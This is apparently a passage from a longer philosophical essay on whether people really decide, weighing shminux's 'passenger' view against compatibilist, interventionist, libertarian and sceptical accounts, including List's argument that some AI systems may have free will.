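When the customer remembers what she told her friend and orders tea, she seems to affect what ends up in her cup. In *Decisions are not about changing the world* (2018), shminux, who also wrote *Agency is bugs and uncertainty*, argues that nobody ever has such an effect. People are like passengers in an invisible car who keep updating their expectations of what lies ahead. They often guess correctly, and they experience these guesses as choices. On this view, a customer who decides on tea has only learned that she lives in the world where she orders tea, and her deliberating did not affect the outcome.

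One of shminux's main examples is Newcomb's problem. A perfect predictor puts $1,000 in one box, and puts $1 million in a second box only if it foresees that you will leave the $1,000 behind. You can take both boxes or only the second. Shminux points out that a perfect predictor leaves only two possible worlds, one in which you take only the second box and get $1 million, and one in which you take both and get $1,000. Although taking both looks sensible because the money is already in place, all you can do is find out which kind of person you are.

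This is a clear way to see what the puzzle allows. But to use it, you have to list your options, work out what you would get from each and act on the answer, which is how the three-drink program chose tea. If the argument persuades someone to take one box, reading it was worth $999,000 to her, so she isn't just watching events like a passenger.

Some readers noticed that shminux seemed to be giving advice. In the post, shminux discusses two people who reason identically and would both gain by cooperating, and says they would probably be smart enough to do so, "at least after reading this post". One reader asked whether shminux hoped that somebody would decide to cooperate because of the post. Shminux had already answered a similar question by saying that recommending and deciding are only how things feel from the inside.

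Another post, *Learning can be deciding*, argues the reverse, that sometimes you can learn something about the world only by making a decision. For example, to find out how warm a room will be in ten minutes, you may first have to decide whether to open the windows or turn on the air conditioning.

### A steering wheel that works

One reader pointed out that real cars have real steering wheels, and asked whether the people who design those wheels are wasting their time. The reader also found it odd that people deny that humans decide anything, yet want to know what a driverless car decided before it crashed. In this reader's view, agency consists of control systems, which experimenters can detect in living things and some machines and show to be absent elsewhere.

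One way to detect control is to disturb something and see whether the system corrects the change. If you open a window in winter, a thermostat turns up the heating until the room is back at 20 degrees, whereas a heater stuck on one setting lets the room cool. When a gust pushes a car towards a ditch, a driver can steer against it and stay on the road, but a passenger turning a toy wheel can't change the car's path. We can tell these cases apart without settling whether anyone has free will.

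Control is not yet decision, though. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, treat a thermostat as a simple reflex agent, which follows a fixed rule about the current temperature. They are interested in agents that model their surroundings, compare what different actions would lead to and reliably take the best one. In their example, someone is deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus. She thinks rain is 80% likely. Exercise is worth 5 points to her and getting wet costs 10, so a wet walk is worth −5 and a dry one 5. The expected value of walking is

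(0.8 × −5) + (0.2 × 5) = −3,

and she takes the bus if she expects it to be better than that. Adlam and colleagues say that such an agent could exist whether or not the universe is deterministic.

A person's brain may piece together the model that guides her, but that model can still steer her actions. In *Saving the Baby*, Ismael (2006) imagines a ship whose crew take readings and plot its position on a map. A computer uses the map to compare routes and orders the crew to head north, which they do without knowing where they are. Ismael thinks Dennett's account of the mind falls awkwardly between such a ship and a termite colony, because on his account the brain draws the map and deliberates, but other systems control movement.

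One could test whether a ship steers by its map by drawing an imaginary reef on the map. The ship will go around the reef if it steers by the map, and sail straight on if the map is only for show. People behave like a ship that steers by its map when they walk the long way home because someone wrongly told them a bridge was closed.

### Two descriptions of one room

shminux's deeper objection is that physics leaves nothing for a decision to do. If the laws of physics account for the movement of every particle in the customer's body, her decision would apparently have to push some of them off course. Another reader replied that causes can operate at two levels of description without either interfering with the other, as long as the levels are consistent. The condition is

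*f*(*tl*(*l*)) ∈ *th*(*f*(*l*)), for every low-level state *l*.

Here *l* is a complete physical description of something, and *tl* is the physical law that turns it into the description for the next moment. The function *f* translates a physical description into an everyday one. The everyday law, *th*, is less precise, so it gives a set of things that may happen next, and ∈ means "is one of". In words, if you let physics run and then translate the result, you must get one of the outcomes you would have predicted by translating first and using the everyday law. This is how it works for a cold room with a thermostat set to 20 degrees:

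| Part of the condition | In the room |
|---|---|
| *l* | Every particle in the room, thermostat and heater at noon |
| *f*(*l*) | "Below 20 degrees, heater off" |
| *th*(*f*(*l*)) | A minute later, either "below 20 degrees, heater on" or "20 degrees or above, heater on" |
| *tl*(*l*) | Every particle at one minute past noon |
| *f*(*tl*(*l*)) | "Below 20 degrees, heater on" |

Translated into everyday terms, the physical result is one of the two outcomes that the everyday law allowed. This must hold for every arrangement of particles that fits the everyday description. If some of those arrangements include a broken wire, the heater will stay off in them and the condition will fail, unless we exclude them by specifying that the thermostat is working.

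So it can be true that the heater came on because the room was cold, even though every particle obeyed the laws of physics. The reader who proposed the condition was comfortable saying that such everyday states are real and cause one another.

However, even a useless everyday law, under which anything might happen next, would meet this condition. A good law also has to rule things out more briefly than the physics could, as with Dennett's real patterns. Even then, it might describe what usually follows what without identifying causes. *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* offers a stricter standard: changing a high-level variable must have the same effect however the change is made. A thermostat's setting passes, since the room warms up whichever hand you use to turn the dial. A thermometer's reading fails, because people will take off their sweaters if you raise it to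 30 degrees by heating the room, but not if you do it by holding a match under the thermometer.

shminux accepted the two-level condition, after replacing "true" with "useful". Physicists say that compressing a gas heats it, although they could in principle describe every molecule instead. shminux agreed that in the same sense a person's decision can cause a change in the world, and called this "a flavor of compatibilism". That concedes most of what the fake steering wheel seemed to deny.

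shminux still rejects free choice, the idea that exactly the same physical state could lead to more than one decision. The reader who proposed the condition agreed that the same state couldn't. Others objected to shminux's claim that alternatives exist only in people's minds. One argued that if physics leaves an event to chance, the event really could have gone differently. shminux replied that physics contains only laws, whether deterministic or probabilistic, and soon declared an impasse.

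They could find out whether decisions make a difference without resolving this. "She would have ordered coffee if it had been decaffeinated" is a claim about a slightly different situation, which people can create to see what happens.

### Changing the reasons

In the interventionist test, we change a person's reasons or information, keep everything else as similar as possible and check whether her action changes. The table gives invented results for the customer's order and for the kick of her leg when a doctor taps below her kneecap, but anyone could test similar cases.

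| What changes | Her order | Her leg |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Tea | Kicks |
| She learns that the coffee is decaffeinated | Coffee | Kicks |
| Someone offers her $50 to do the opposite | Coffee | Kicks |
| The doctor taps the wrong spot | Tea | Stays still |

Her reasons affect her order but not her reflex. The three-drink program would also pass the test, because its order changes when the drinks' values change, so passing doesn't require an undetermined choice. Many actions fall between the order and the reflex. Someone with a cough can hold it back until the end of a song, but perhaps not until the end of a concert.

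*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2024) gives two conditions for an intention to make the difference to an action. Suppose a committee member raises her arm because she intends to vote yes. Her intention made the difference if she would not have raised her arm without it, and would still have raised her arm in similar circumstances with the same intention.

List replies to the objection that the customer's brain state alone may cause what she does, since nobody can change what she knows without changing her brain. He argues that an exact brain state is too specific to be what made the difference. The committee member could have had the same intention with a few neurons firing differently, and her arm would still have gone up. Knowing her intention is more useful for predicting or influencing her vote than knowing the state of each neuron.

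The test also brings out a distinction that doctors need and the passenger's view leaves out. shminux discusses an imaginary lesion that makes people love smoking and usually gives them cancer, although smoking itself is harmless. shminux thinks it makes no difference to the smoker whether the lesion causes both or the desire to smoke causes the cancer, because she would observe the same correlation. shminux admits that the difference might matter if somebody could cure the lesion, but people do want to know whether a treatment would work. A drug that only removes the desire to smoke will prevent the cancer if the desire causes it, but not if the lesion causes both.

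In practice, nobody can make the same choice twice with only one reason changed, so researchers have to compare similar choices. The hundred choices between homes in Morris and colleagues' studies are good evidence that reasons affect choices, but they do not show that people have to be conscious of those reasons.

### What Wegner denied

Many philosophers have read Daniel Wegner as denying that conscious intentions ever cause actions. In *When consciousness matters*, Nahmias (2002) considers three things Wegner might have meant when he called conscious will an illusion.

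When Wegner called conscious will an illusion, he might have meant that no ghostly soul moves the body, but most psychologists and philosophers already agree with that. He might have meant that consciousness affects nothing, like a steam whistle that the engine sounds but which doesn't help move the train. However, Wegner thought the feeling of will does have effects, such as helping people remember what they have done and feel responsible for it. Nahmias thinks Wegner most likely meant that one brain system produces actions while another produces the experience of willing them, too late to influence them.

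The evidence that separate systems produce an action and the feeling of willing it is weak. When surgeons stimulated patients' brains, some patients disowned the resulting movements and others felt that they had willed them. Wegner took this to show that the feeling has a different source from the action. But Nahmias points out that the current may have acted on a single chain of causes at different points. A doctor who taps a patient's knee also produces a movement that she doesn't feel she willed, but this doesn't show that her will never moves her leg.

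Nahmias makes a similar point about Wegner's other examples. People can move a table at a séance without meaning to, but this does not show that intentions have no effect when people do have them, just as a fire that starts without a match does not show that matches never start fires.

Wegner's examples also mostly concern the last few moments before a movement. When people decide to drive home or propose marriage, they do most of their conscious thinking beforehand and leave the details to habit. Nahmias mentions the footballer Tiffany Milbrett, who scored a late equaliser in the final of the 2000 Olympics and said afterwards, "I had no thoughts. My body just did what it did." Athletes train so that they can play this way, and they still feel responsible for how they play. Libet's timings cover about a second before a wrist movement, so they do not show whether such plans and training have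 effects.

Marvan (2021), in *Was Wegner rejecting mental causality?*, thinks that Wegner's critics have misread him. Wegner distinguished the feeling of willing an action from the processes that produce the action, and claimed that the feeling is unreliable evidence about those processes. It would be strange to expect the feeling to cause the action. If someone turns on a light, it matters whether she intended to press the switch, not whether she felt herself willing it. In 2003 Wegner asked whether his theory meant that conscious thought does not cause action, and answered, "It does not mean this at all." A year later, he wrote that we should be fairly certain that the mind has a causal role in behaviour.

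Wegner contributed to the confusion by writing in his 2002 book that "the real causes of human action are unconscious". Marvan also calls Wegner's best-known diagram unfortunate, because it seems to exclude conscious thoughts from the causes of action. Whatever Wegner meant, his experiments could support only Marvan's version, because they tested whether people can tell when they have caused something. If people are often wrong about this, the feeling of agency is unreliable, but their conscious thoughts may still cause their actions.

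Wegner proposed using the interventionist test again here, comparing what people do with and without a conscious intention to see whether the intention has effects. Marvan cites a 2013 experiment in which Volker Zschorlich and Rüdiger Köhling used magnetic brain stimulation to study wrist movements. They found evidence that a conscious effort to make a particular movement plays a strong part in producing it. However, people who consciously try to move a wrist probably also differ in their unconscious brain activity, so it is hard to be sure that the conscious effort matters.

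The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad goes much further than Wegner. He argues that people never do anything because they feel like it, since feelings cannot have any independent causal power unless the mind can move matter by telekinesis. But if a feeling is a brain process, it can have effects without any independent power. Nahmias notes that biologists accept that genes have effects even though genes are made of molecules. Harnad would fairly reply that this does not explain why the brain process has to feel like anything. But even if he is right about feelings, the customer's beliefs about coffee could still lead her to choose tea.

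### Does anybody deny that people decide?

Compatibilists disagree about whether the experience of freedom is accurate. In *Causal Compatibilism about Agentive Phenomenology*, Horgan describes what it is like to close your hand into a fist. You seem to be the source of the movement yourself, rather than having a wish and then watching your hand carry it out. Horgan considers whether this experience would be false if physical events have physical causes, if determinism is true, or if your own thoughts and wishes cause your movements. The last possibility is surprising because philosophers usually defend agency by showing that thoughts cause actions. But when people feel a mental state move their body, such as when exasperation makes an eye twitch, the movement does not feel like something they are doing.

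Horgan and Timmons (2022), in *Is Agentive Freedom a Secondary Quality?*, argue that none of this makes the experience of freedom false. When people see one thing cause another, it usually looks like one billiard ball hitting the next. Their own actions don't feel like that, so they can easily conclude that their actions don't feel caused in any way. But there are other kinds of cause, such as the nerve activity that controls digestion, which nobody experiences as colliding billiard balls. On their view, which they call uniform compatibilism, the experience of freedom and ordinary statements about freedom can both be true in a deterministic world.

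Illusionist compatibilism holds that the experience of free choice is misleading, but that statements about free choice can still be true. It compares freedom to colour. Even if an apple lacks the simple redness it seems to have, "the apple is red" can be true because the apple looks red in good light. Similarly, the customer might wrongly experience her choice as undetermined, while "she chose freely" is true because nobody forced her and she could act on her own reasons.

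Horgan and Timmons reject this view. They think people can tell by introspection that colours seem to be simple features of surfaces, but not that choices seem to have no causes. They also see no obvious benefit in experiencing choices as uncaused. Deery, who once set out a version of illusionist compatibilism without endorsing it, has since rejected it too. But the view gets some support from participants who told Deery and his colleagues that their feeling of freedom was inconsistent with determinism. If illusionist compatibilism is true, the experience of freedom misleads people every day, but their decisions are still real and free.

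List asks less about experience and more about what people can do. He thinks someone has free will if she meets three conditions:

1. She acts on goals and beliefs.
2. She has more than one possible action to choose from.
3. Her intentions make the difference to what she does.

Dennett considers a system an agent if treating it as one is useful enough for predicting what it does. List prefers to treat that usefulness as evidence that the system really is an agent. He applies the conditions for free will to AI systems as well as people, and concludes that some AI systems may have free will in this practical sense.

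Dennett and List also disagree about whether acting freely requires alternatives. When Martin Luther refused to renounce his criticism of the Church, he supposedly said that he could do no other. Dennett thinks Luther acted freely anyway. List thinks that Luther could have backed down, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do.

List tries to reconcile alternative possibilities with determinism by distinguishing levels of description. The exact state of the customer's body may allow only one order, but her tastes, her beliefs and the money in her purse might allow either tea or coffee, just as "below 20 degrees, heater off" allowed two outcomes a minute later. An incompatibilist can object that leaving out details does not give anyone a power she lacks. The room also had two possible outcomes at the everyday level, and nobody thinks it was free to choose between them.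 List can correctly reply that the room fails his other two conditions, but this suggests that those conditions mostly explain why the customer would count as free and the room would not.

Libertarians think alternatives have to be open at the physical level too. Potter (2025), in *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, argues that modern physics does not support determinism, and that people can have several actions physically open to them while still controlling which one they take. If so, their choices are neither fixed in advance nor a matter of luck. shminux objected to a similar idea, arguing that if a quantum event settles the outcome, the person didn't make the choice. A reader answered that the person is the whole system, including any random events inside it. That may make the choice the person's own, but it gives them no more control over the random events.

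Adlam and colleagues allow some randomness in an agent's choices, but note that choosing entirely at random would be useless. They also show that a purely quantum system could not deliberate. To compare actions, an agent has to copy its model of the world and test a different action in each copy, and quantum physics rules out copying an unknown quantum state.

Sceptics such as Derk Pereboom and Robert Sapolsky deny that people have the freedom needed to be truly responsible for what they do. As List summarises their view, a supposedly free choice is no more under a person's control than a reflex. Taken literally, this is wrong, because the customer's order depends on what she knows and her knee-jerk reflex does not. The sceptics' better argument is that she did not choose the sources of her reasons, such as a body that reacts badly to coffee or the upbringing that made her careful about sleep.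 Even if she had, something else would have shaped that choice. This argument assumes that she acted for reasons, so it does not imply that she never decided.

List replies that judges do not expect anyone to have controlled their own upbringing. They only distinguish someone who planned a crime from someone who did harm while sleepwalking. A sceptic may think that judges expect too little. shminux quotes a joke by the writer Ambrose Bierce, in which a philosopher says that hanging is unjust because there is no free will, and an officer agrees that there is none but answers, "We hang because we must."

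| Position | Do people decide? | Are their choices free? | Is the experience of freedom accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform compatibilism | Yes | Often | Usually |
| Illusionist compatibilism | Yes | Often | No |
| List | Yes | When they meet his three conditions | Not part of his test |
| Libertarianism | Yes | Yes, because determinism is false | Usually |
| Scepticism about responsibility | Yes | Not in the way responsibility requires | Not if it presents that kind of freedom |
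| shminux | Only as a useful description | No | No |

Only shminux comes close to denying that people decide, and even shminux accepts that a decision can count as a cause in the same sense as the compression of a gas. In a survey that List cites, nearly 60% of philosophers described themselves as compatibilists, meaning that they see no conflict between determinism and free choice, though this does not show that compatibilism is true.

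### Two ways of thinking that conflict

Even if decisions and physical causes are compatible, many people find them hard to reconcile. *A psychological explanation of the problem of free will* proposes that people have evolved separate systems for thinking about minds and physical objects. The system for minds treats predictable mechanisms as the opposite of agency, while the system for objects treats the mind as the product of mechanisms that could not have done anything else. When people think about a brain making a choice, they use both systems and get conflicting answers.

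This proposal fits shminux's report that things seem less like agents the more we know about how they work. It also fits Horgan's report that he finds it virtually impossible to imagine experiencing the same movement both as his own action and as the effect of his mental states. And it would explain why people can follow an argument for compatibilism and still feel that something is wrong with it.

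But the conflict cannot be as strict as the proposal suggests, because the programmer of the food-hunting robot credited it with some agency. People also switch easily between the two ways of thinking. For example, a woman whose friend is unusually irritable may ask what has upset him, and then whether he has eaten.

The evolutionary claim needs more support too. Two ways of thinking can conflict even if people learned both. A cook and a botanist will disagree about whether a tomato is a vegetable, but nobody would explain this by evolved systems for cooking and botany. It would help to know whether both ways of thinking about minds appear early in childhood and in very different cultures, and whether people who switch between them more easily are less troubled by determinism.

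*A psychological explanation of the problem of free will* also suggests that understanding why people see a problem does much to solve it. That seems too optimistic, because even a complete account of why two beliefs seem to conflict would leave open whether they do. Psychologists can explain why the lines in the Müller-Lyer figure look unequal, but we have to measure the lines to show that they are the same length.
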